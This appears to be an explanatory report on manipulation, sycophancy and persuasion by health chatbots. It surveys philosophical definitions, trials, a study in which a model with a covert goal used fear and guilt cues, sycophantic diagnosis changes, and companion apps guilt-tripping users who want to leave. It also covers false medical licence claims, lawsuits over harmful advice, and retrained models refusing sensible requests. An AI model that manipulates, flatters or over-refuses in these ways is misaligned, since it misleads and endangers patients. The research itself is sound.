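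Some philosophers also count pressure as manipulation. Unlike coercion, pressure makes refusing unpleasant but not impossible. A chatbot that responds to every refusal with "Are you sure?" wears the patient down without hiding anything or saying anything false. Of the four replies, only the one with the invented closeness clearly pressures the patient. Pressure is hard to use as a definition because it comes in degrees. A doctor who says "I really think you should take this" also makes it harder to refuse, and few people would call that manipulation.

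### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. In this account, $M$ aims to manipulate $S$ if and only if

1. $M$ aims for $S$ to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
2. $M$ disregards whether the method reveals to $S$ any reasons that $S$ has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator in this sense may sincerely believe that the patient has excellent reasons to take a statin, but is careless about whether the chosen method shows the patient those reasons. The invented closeness is a clear example, since a chatbot's supposed heartbreak is no reason to take a drug.

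Whether the framing and the factual reply are manipulative depends on how the clinic chose them. Suppose the clinic tests ten wordings and keeps whichever gets the most acceptances. Its influence is careless even if the winner is the factual reply, because it would have kept the winner whether or not it informed anyone. This still counts as manipulation, though the label may seem odd, because the patient got the right information only by luck. The same test could select the heartbroken chatbot next month.

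Read literally, Klenk's definition doesn't cover a chatbot that hides a drug's side effects. It mentions only reasons *for* taking the drug, and a chatbot can carefully reveal all of those while suppressing every reason against. Most people would think this a plain case of manipulation.

| Reply | Hidden influence | Faulty belief or feeling | Pressure | Careless influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
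| Facts | Only if the chatbot hides its aim | No | No | Only if chosen just because it works |
| Framing | Usually | If the patient misjudges the benefit | No | If chosen just because it works |
| Invented closeness | Not if the patient sees through it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving out side effects | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |

None of the four accounts handles every case well, but a clinic doesn't have to choose between them. A chatbot passes all four tests if it is open about its aim, gives benefits and harms in plain numbers and doesn't badger the patient, provided that the clinic chose this approach because it informs people.

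### Manipulation without intention

Most of these accounts describe a manipulator who wants something, and it is doubtful that an LLM wants anything. If it leaves out the side effects because it often gives incomplete answers, that is an error but not obviously manipulation.

One view is that only people manipulate and a chatbot is their tool. The clinic wrote the instruction to increase acceptance, and the developer decided which answers to reward in post-training. This view is practical because it assigns responsibility to someone who can be questioned, sued or persuaded to change the product. Its weakness is that training can produce techniques nobody chose, such as flattery, which human ratings can encourage.

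The opposite view is that an aim need not be conscious. Klenk notes that a recommender system designed to keep users engaged sometimes operates autonomously, and might itself count as an agent of manipulation. Training can also leave a model with a stable tendency to move people towards some result, regardless of what they have reason to do. The term "careless influence" fits such a system fairly well, and Klenk doesn't require the manipulator's disregard for reasons to be conscious. It also makes little difference to the patient whether anybody intended the influence.

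A language model given a covert goal can use manipulative techniques without being asked to. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. In the conversations about public policy, 8.8% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, even though the researchers hadn't asked for manipulative techniques. When they explicitly asked for such techniques, the figure was 30.3%.

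We should probably attribute the intention to the developer or operator, and also give them a duty to look for manipulative techniques they did not intend. A company that knows its training can produce guilt trips and doesn't check for them is careless in much the way Klenk describes. It can check what the model writes without settling whether the model has intentions.

Manipulative cues are hard to identify reliably. Akbulut and colleagues used an LLM to detect them, and it was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples but only 57.3% on a set with many borderline ones. On a small borderline sample, human experts agreed only slightly with the LLM and no more often than chance with laypeople. The reported rates of manipulative replies are therefore rough estimates.

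### Four models of the doctor's role

How much persuasion a patient should expect also depends on what a doctor is for. Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel distinguished four models of the relationship in 1992, and Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, apply them to LLMs:

- **Paternalistic.** The doctor decides what is best, and this judgement outweighs the patient's preferences. The hesitant patient hears "You need this drug."
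- **Informative.** The doctor supplies the facts and the patient decides, as in the factual reply.
- **Interpretive.** The doctor also helps patients work out what they care about. Someone who dreads a stroke more than anything may decide differently from someone who hates taking pills.
- **Deliberative.** The doctor acts like a friend or teacher, discusses which health values are worth pursuing, and may try to persuade the patient but not coerce them.

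Paternalism can be right in an emergency, when there is no time to explore the patient's values, but there is plenty of time to do so when deciding whether to take a statin. The deliberative model is the most relevant to manipulation because it allows persuasion, so whether that persuasion becomes manipulation depends on how the doctor or chatbot does it.

Zohny and colleagues had GPT-4 write a dialogue in each style about the same 43-year-old woman with breast cancer. The styles were recognisable in the dialogues. The interpretive doctor, for example, asked what mattered most in her life and learned about her children and her job. The treatment also differed between styles. The paternalistic doctor recommended a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, while the deliberative doctor settled on a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and a margin around it, followed by radiation.

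The paternalistic doctor also argued for mastectomy as a way "to prevent any possibility of recurrence", which no operation can guarantee. GPT-4 had been instructed to be paternalistic, and it exaggerated as part of that role without being instructed to. On Noggle's account, a patient who believed this claim would have been manipulated. With only one dialogue per style, from an old model that also wrote the patient's lines, we can't tell how often this happens or how real patients would respond.

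Zohny and colleagues suggest letting patients choose the style, since people differ in how much guidance they want and doctors often lack the time to adapt. They warn that patients may pick a style that reinforces what they already think. For example, someone who chooses the informative style may keep a false assumption that a human doctor would have noticed and challenged. They also warn of unintended manipulation, because it is unclear whether a model told to "actively persuade" would stick to balanced reasons or would exploit biases and select the studies that favour one treatment.

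A system can steer patients without any persuasive language. Zohny and colleagues recall a criticism of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by quality of life. A patient who cares more about quality of life gets a list in the wrong order, with no sign that it reflects a value judgement.

### Steering towards a healthy choice

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" for a change in how options are presented that steers people toward one without forbidding the others. A chatbot could nudge the hesitant patient by mentioning the statin's benefits first, or by offering to set a daily reminder.

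One argument for nudging is that neutral presentation is often impossible. The chatbot has to mention something first, and "8 falls to 6", "a quarter less" and "2 points less" will probably have different effects even when they describe the same reduction in risk. If some influence is unavoidable, it may as well favour health. Many patients also fail to do things they want to do, such as taking a drug every day, and a nudge can help them without taking away their right to refuse. Without nudges, some people will have strokes that could have been prevented.

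Defenders of autonomy reply that a good result doesn't make a decision the patient's own. Susser and colleagues hold that only some nudges are manipulative, but they don't exempt a nudge because its aim is healthy, as the martini articles show. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they call the damage to autonomy a deeper harm than any economic loss. On Klenk's milder view, a nudge is manipulative if its designers chose the method because it works, even if they also care about the person's reasons, but it could still be permissible. Klenk suspects that parents often manipulate young children acceptably, but an adult deciding about a statin is not in a young child's position.

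The statin is also not obviously the right choice, since many people would find a 2-point reduction in risk worth a daily pill and others could reasonably decline it. The case for nudging is stronger when nearly everyone would agree on the goal, such as finishing a course of treatment they have already chosen. A chatbot can also adapt its approach to each person's weak points and do this with a very large number of people, whereas a persuasive doctor affects one practice.

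A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the patient knew about it. The evidence is mixed and comes from outside health. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people about a campaign chatbot's persuasive purpose reduced its effect by 6.83 points compared with a notice without this information. People who were told also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that used evidence to argue against conspiracy theories lowered belief by 9.1 points when people knew it would try to persuade them, about as much as when they didn't know. Openness may weaken persuasion less when it relies on evidence, though the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

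By this test, putting the benefits first and offering a reminder are probably acceptable, because the chatbot could openly explain both to the patient. Leaving out the muscle pain is not acceptable, because a clinic could not expect the omission to keep working if it told the patient that the aim was to get them to agree. The same is true of the invented closeness, however much the patient would gain from the drug.

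### Trials on vaccination

The most careful test of LLM persuasion in health so far concerns the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain in March and April 2025 whose children, as far as the parents knew, had not had the vaccine. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating within a year at 27 out of 100.

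The researchers randomly assigned parents to receive no message, to see official public health materials, or to chat with one of two versions of GPT-4o, for at least three minutes. They instructed both versions to encourage vaccination and gave them the parent's main reason for hesitating. One version wrote in its usual long style, and the other in a conversational tone with at most three sentences per message. The table shows the effect on parents' intentions to vaccinate as Cohen's $d$, the difference from the no-message group divided by the standard deviation.

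| What parents saw | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public health materials | 0.53 | Still higher than with no message | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 0.33 | Still higher than with no message | No clear effect |

A personalised conversation therefore did no better than a page of about 600 words, and its effect faded sooner. None of the messages increased actual vaccination within 45 days, although that is a short time to arrange it. Parents in the chatbot groups were more likely to drop out before the first measurement. The trial was also somewhat smaller than planned, so it could have missed small lasting effects.

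In a trial in China, access to a chatbot led more parents to have their daughters vaccinated against HPV or book an appointment. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomized 180 school classes in early 2024 and analysed data from 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. For two weeks, parents in half the classes could use a chatbot built on GPT-4 and a database that health experts had verified. The others got the usual local vaccine promotion. In the chatbot group 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these were bookings, which parents reported themselves. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group received the vaccine within the two weeks.

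Parents with the chatbot were also more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% against 17.6%), and they scored 0.7 points higher on a ten-point test of knowledge and ability to spot rumours. Their stated willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine did not change significantly. This might be what helpful, non-manipulative influence looks like, since the parents learned something and then asked a professional. However, the researchers sent them the chatbot's link every four days, and these reminders may have produced some of the effect. Nobody has reported whether the effect lasted beyond the two weeks.

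The two trials don't contradict each other, because they differ in country, length of access and comparison group. Together they show that intentions are a poor stand-in for behaviour, since intentions rose without more vaccinations in one trial and bookings rose without more willingness in the other. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found the same gap in politics, where the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got people to act. The effect probably also depends on how demanding the action is. Sehgal and colleagues cite a trial on bowel cancer screening in which a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test at home but not to have a colonoscopy.

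### Accurate facts and manipulative technique

In the vaccination trials, chatbots were told to promote something that health authorities recommend. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation itself. Of their 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, 3,189 did a health task. Each person chose a topic such as sleep and rated their preference between two fictitious supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects. A third of them then read one-sided information cards. The others talked for at least five turns with a Gemini 3 Pro chatbot that secretly promoted one supplement. The researchers either instructed the chatbot to use manipulative techniques or gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive.

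| Condition | Switched to the promoted supplement | Preferred it more strongly | Gave up some bonus pay for a trial supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot told to manipulate | 55% | 59% | 11% |
| Chatbot with a covert goal only | 41% | 50% | 10% |
| Information cards | 46% | 58% | 10% |

The first column covers people who initially preferred the other supplement, and the second covers people who already leaned towards the promoted one or had no preference. The chatbot told to manipulate persuaded more people to switch than the cards did (odds ratio 1.42, confidence interval 1.11 to 1.82). The chatbot with only a covert goal did no better than the cards at getting people to switch and was significantly worse at strengthening an existing preference. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on spending or on willingness to consult a health adviser. The researchers measured everything in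 one session, so the results don't show whether any change lasted.

The gap between 55% and 41% is the most direct evidence that manipulative instructions make an LLM more persuasive about health. In the policy and finance tasks, the two chatbots persuaded similar numbers of people to switch. But manipulative technique may not explain the gap in the health task. Participants found the health chatbot that was banned from deception repetitive and not very knowledgeable, which may be why it persuaded fewer people. The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, where appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. The supplements were also fictitious, so people had no experience with them and could not look them up, as they could with a real drug.

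Experiments on other topics suggest that LLMs change people's minds mainly through factual content. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments had much less effect on conspiracy beliefs than all the versions that could use them. The same may be true for health. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports that the screening chatbot relied mainly on practical details and teaching. In the HPV trial, exchanges that focused on personal empathy were associated with lower intentions to vaccinate. In the Chinese trial, however, parents who used the chatbot's warm "nurse" persona were about twice as likely to vaccinate or book as those who used only the "expert" one. Neither comparison was randomized, and hesitant parents may prompt a chatbot to show more empathy, while parents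 who are keener to vaccinate may try more of its features.

If facts persuade best, a company that only wants results has less reason to use guilt or false friendship, but it still has a reason to choose which facts to present. A chatbot that lists every benefit of a statin and none of its side effects gives plenty of accurate information, and experiments that compare facts with no facts can't detect that omission. Being persuaded by facts also doesn't necessarily make people better at judging claims themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI corrected false beliefs but didn't give people a lasting ability to recognise misinformation on their own.

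Short experiments may also exaggerate the effect of covert persuasion in daily life, because they make people discuss the chosen topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested an assistant that secretly argued for one side on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Of the 1,422 people assigned to it, only 44% had a conversation in which it did so. An assistant secretly instructed to argue for or against statins would probably get more chances to do so with people who already ask it about their cholesterol.

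## How flattery, attachment and commercial interests shape health conversations

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments had been told what to promote, but a chatbot can also steer patients without such instructions, by agreeing with what they already believe. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. In 2025 a chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. Both beliefs were false. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the chatbot cited and misdescribed, and both contradicted the chatbot. Riley still refused treatment, changed his mind too late, and died of the cancer.

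Researchers have measured how readily models give in to patients, which a single case can't show, and have traced part of the cause to training.

### How training rewards agreement

Raters can't judge every answer a model writes during post-training, so developers usually train a reward model, a second program that learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers and predicts how much they would like a new one. If raters lean slightly towards answers that agree with the user, adjusting the chatbot towards high predicted rewards can turn that lean into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this procedure). In a simplified version of their analysis, every answer that agrees with a patient's mistake has reward $r_a$ and every answer that corrects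 it has reward $r_c$. The standard reward model then assumes that

$$P(\text{rater prefers agreement}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_c)}}$$

and idealised training changes the odds that the chatbot agrees:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta (r_a - r_c)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the developer pushes towards high rewards. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, so that $e^{r_a - r_c} = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and the untrained model agrees with the mistake in 20% of its answers. With $\beta = 1$ it will agree in 27%, and with $\beta = 4$ in 56%. If raters instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, the same training with $\beta = 4$ would cut agreement to 5%. Training has little effect on mistakes that the model almost never endorses to begin with.

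Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreeing with users or correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and used the reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On the rest, training should make a model more willing to correct people.

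Researchers disagree about how far human raters are to blame for sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 choices by raters and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer they preferred. The effect was modest, though, and raters also favoured truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In a newer dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement concerned users who were right, which isn't sycophancy.

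The exceptions depended on who was rating. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the raters from five countries slightly disfavoured it. This suggests that developers can keep using human ratings and still reduce sycophancy if they choose raters and instructions carefully.

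Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with LLM judges whose scoring guides emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than when the guides downplayed those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

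On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It said afterwards that it was adding such a test.

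Users' approval is a poor safeguard against flattery because people tend to like being flattered. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. In one of their experiments, also described in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Fortune (2026) reported that participants rated flattering and unflattering answers as about equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery. Someone who hopes to hear that a lump is harmless may well react in the same way, but these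 experiments were about quarrels and didn't test health conversations.

### When the patient is wrong

Patients' questions often rest on a mistake. Someone who doesn't know that acetaminophen (paracetamol) and Tylenol are the same drug might ask why one is safer than the other. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models illogical requests of this kind, using the brand and generic names of 50 drugs. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match these names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests and Llama3-8B with 47. Llama3-70B did best but refused only 21.

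Because the models already had the relevant knowledge, small changes to the prompt helped a lot. Telling them they were allowed to refuse raised GPT-4o's refusals from none to 31 of the 50 requests, and GPT-4's to 32. When the prompt also told them to recall the facts about the drugs first, both refused 47 requests and correctly explained why. Llama3-8B began to refuse too, but mostly without giving the right reason.

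After further training on 300 examples, and without any hints, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that were not in its training set, up from 12, and gave the right reason in 79. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a retrained Llama3-8B complied with only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Refusing a quarter or more of sensible questions would still be a serious drawback for patients.

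Newer models do better but still give way. In October 2026 Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model first listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another LLM then played a patient who insisted three times on a particular wrong diagnosis, without adding any symptoms or test results. The wrong diagnosis might be close to the right one, unrelated to it, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". The table shows four of the models:

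| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient suggested a close but wrong one | Adopted an invented disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models that ordinary users got for free at the time, adopted the patient's close but wrong diagnosis in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively. More often, they switched from their first diagnosis to a third one that nobody had proposed. Extra medical training clearly helped MedGemma, a version of Gemma.

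Even when a patient named no disease, mild doubt from the patient changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations, averaged over the nine models. Models most often accepted a patient's own belief (43.0%) when the patient said that they had a rare disease and that doctors had long dismissed them. Such claims are hard for a model to handle because doctors do overlook rare diseases. A good response would ask for new evidence or suggest a test that could confirm or rule out the disease.

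High confidence gave models only limited protection against mild doubt. Even after rating its confidence in its first diagnosis 5 out of 5, MedGemma abandoned that diagnosis in 27% of conversations and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 94%. Reconsidering made every model less accurate here, though it can be reasonable because the first diagnosis may be wrong. The two free-tier models lost about 12 percentage points on exam-style cases when the patient suggested a close but wrong diagnosis. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the results may differ for people who use that mode.

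Treatment advice also weakens under pressure. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, put 600 scripted conversations to 20 models. In each one, a patient with an unsafe belief sent five increasingly forceful messages, for instance about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen. The share of answers that supported the unsafe belief changed as follows:

| Patient's message | Unsafe agreement |
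| --- | --- |
| Asks the question | 5.9% |
| Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| Cites friends and family | 39.0% |
| Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

These models would have seemed fairly safe in a test that stopped after the first message. The dip at the third message is weak evidence of improvement, because nearly half of those answers were too ambiguous to classify. The models did worst when patients resisted advice to seek care, which is consistent with the concern that playing down symptoms can distort triage.

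These rates probably overstate the danger for typical users. Few people press a chatbot so methodically, the LLM that graded the answers counted mixed ones as unsafe, and many of the models were small or old. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, with unsafe agreement in 21.9% of its answers, although half of its conversations contained at least one such answer. Telling models not to be sycophantic lowered the average rate from 58.0% to 43.9%. Joy and Farhan also tried a reasoning mode on four models. The first unsafe answer came later in three of them but earlier in Phi-4-Mini.

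Personal information can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Long but impersonal text lowered it slightly. The questions were not specifically medical, but health products increasingly supply models with this kind of personal context. A model needs to know about a patient's kidney disease to advise on painkillers, so developers would have to test their models with personal context rather than leave it out.

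### Warmth and attachment

Training a model to sound warmer can make its advice less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, retrained five models, including GPT-4o, to give warmer answers with the same content. The models' error rate on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Across all the tasks, which also covered general knowledge and conspiracy theories, the warm versions' error rate was 6.8 points higher than the originals' on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. Two models retrained to be cold lost little or no accuracy, so retraining alone did not cause the errors.

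Warm models may be least reliable for users who are sad or afraid, as people asking about an illness often are. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth alone, and a developer who also rewarded accuracy might avoid much of the loss in reliability without making a health chatbot cold.

Warmth also encourages emotional attachment to the chatbot. Human-like phrases such as "I'm here for you" suggest that somebody cares. Memory lets the chatbot ask about yesterday's pain, as a friend would. It is also available at any hour and never in a hurry, unlike many patients' doctors. The American Council on Science and Health's *The Only Listener in the Room* quotes a patient who told The New York Times that ChatGPT "never rushes me out of the chat". The same article warns that this attention can lead people to trust the chatbot more than its abilities justify.

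Companion and role-play apps let people talk to characters, some of which claim to be doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five sites, including Replika and Talkie, gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when a reporter asked for one. On some of these sites, the reporter had first created the doctor by typing in a description. A month earlier, Pennsylvania had sued another site, Character.AI, over similar claims.

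Companion apps may also discourage people from leaving. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes to such apps. Roughly two in five drew a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In their experiments, replies like these kept people chatting longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Companion apps are not health products, but lonely or depressed people use them too.

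### Dependence, delusions and suicidal users

It is hard to show that chatbots make people dependent. In a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, published in 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so people who were already lonely may have used it more. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to a flattering chatbot and found that it made them more willing to return. Random assignment makes this evidence firmer, but it supports a narrower point, because the experiments measured intentions after a single interaction, not dependence.

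OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, because many people have these problems whether or not they use a chatbot. But with this many users, even a rare failure in such conversations could affect many people.

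Sycophancy in a chatbot could plausibly strengthen a user's delusion. The user states an odd belief, the model agrees and elaborates, and the user takes this as confirmation and states the belief more strongly. As the conversation grows, it contains more statements of the belief for the model to agree with. Manoranjan and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots and users reinforced each other's false beliefs in this way over long conversations.

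Individual cases fit this pattern but don't prove it. Jacob Irwin alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT convinced him he could bend time. Good Morning America reported that, according to the complaint, a crisis team found that he seemed manic and blamed "string theory" and AI. In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* includes a statement that the company has kept improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. Mania and delusions can begin without a chatbot, and a sleepless, excited person may use one far more than usual, so heavy use could be a result of the illness or a cause of it.

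A chatbot can also reinforce an anxiety disorder while giving only true information. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of someone who fears they caught HIV from a door handle. Therapists try to help such patients learn that the feared disaster doesn't happen even when they don't seek reassurance. A chatbot that goes through unlikely scenarios and then reassures the patient treats the fear as reasonable each time the patient asks. This theory is based on clinical knowledge and hasn't yet been tested in trials.

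There is also evidence of benefit. In a trial at Dartmouth College, published in 2025, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can overstate its effect, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. Therabot's developers also built it for therapy, and staff monitored the conversations. The result is good evidence that a carefully supervised chatbot can help, but weak evidence about unsupervised general chatbots or companion apps.

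### Clinics, advertising and engagement

A chatbot that searches the web may pass on a company's marketing. According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), a study in the BMJ journal *Connections Digital Health & AI* tested this with stem cell treatments. Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots about stem cells and autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy, with questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links. Businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, while government and other public institutions accounted for 3.7%.

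| Chatbot | Share of links to for-profit providers |
| --- | --- |
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Many of these clinics make unsupported claims about treating the three conditions, and some of their customers are parents desperate to help a child. A user who sees a confident statement with a small link beside it may not notice that the source is selling something. About 17% of the for-profit links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that the questions had not mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in search results.

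The clinics could have gotten these links just by writing pages that matched common questions, without paying the chatbot companies. The range from 0.8% to 53% suggests that a developer can largely prevent this by choosing sources more carefully. Still, the links don't show how many answers were wrong, since a chatbot could cite a clinic and then warn against it. Good sources don't guarantee good advice either. Grok linked to the fewest clinics, but it made more major safety errors than the other two chatbots in Xiao and colleagues' test on breathing problems.

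BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an earlier audit, from February 2025, of five chatbots' answers about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers chose these topics because misinformation about them is common, so the rate of problematic answers may be lower for everyday health questions.

Advertising is a more visible commercial influence. When OpenAI announced a test of adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said they would not influence answers or appear near sensitive topics such as health and mental health. The following month, Anthropic said Claude would remain free of adverts. Companies can change such policies, and a ban on adverts removes neither links to clinics nor the company's interest in keeping people engaged. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason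 to curb sycophancy because it brings users back, and this also applies to a chatbot funded by subscriptions.

People can also deliberately set up a chatbot to spread health falsehoods.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. According to Quartz (2026), Winters alleges that he consulted ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure, and that it repeatedly dismissed his concerns. He says it advised him to rest in a recliner at home and told him he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes.

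On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the lung's arteries. He survived. Long periods of sitting still make clots more likely, and he says his doctors thought his immobility had probably made things worse.

Winters also alleges that ChatGPT used his faith to keep him engaged. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* quotes messages from the complaint, including "God did not design your body to endlessly fail" and another that described his staying at home as a form of worship. He said in a statement quoted by FindLaw that ChatGPT "manipulated my own language and beliefs because it knew I was a pastor". According to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical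 care, diagnosis or treatment.

If the quoted messages are accurate, they would count as manipulation under several philosophical accounts, even if the model intended nothing, because a patient's faith is not evidence about whether he has a blood clot. A model that adopts a pastor's religious language and approves of what he is already doing is behaving much as sycophancy research would predict. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering update more than two months before the embolism, so that update alone can't explain messages from July. A few selected lines can't show whether ChatGPT also urged him to see a doctor, so the full conversations will matter a great deal.

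The Next Web, citing Futurism, describes the case as the first known lawsuit to argue that a general chatbot's maker should be liable for bad medical advice. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as medical advice, because the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, had already sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that on the day of the overdose ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested that he could add Benadryl. The family's lawyers want the court to order OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until independent testing shows that it is safe, according to Futurism's *Not a Doctor*.

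## What the law requires of health chatbots

None of the United States, the European Union and Britain has a single law on health chatbots. Rules on medical devices, manipulation, discrimination and liability each cover part of what a chatbot does. Most depend on what the developer says the product is for or who is using it, so a wrong answer that would break several rules in a clinic may be legal when someone uses the chatbot at home.

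### Intended purpose and medical devices

In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the maker's intent from labels, advertising and other outward evidence. Higher-risk devices need the agency's permission before sale.

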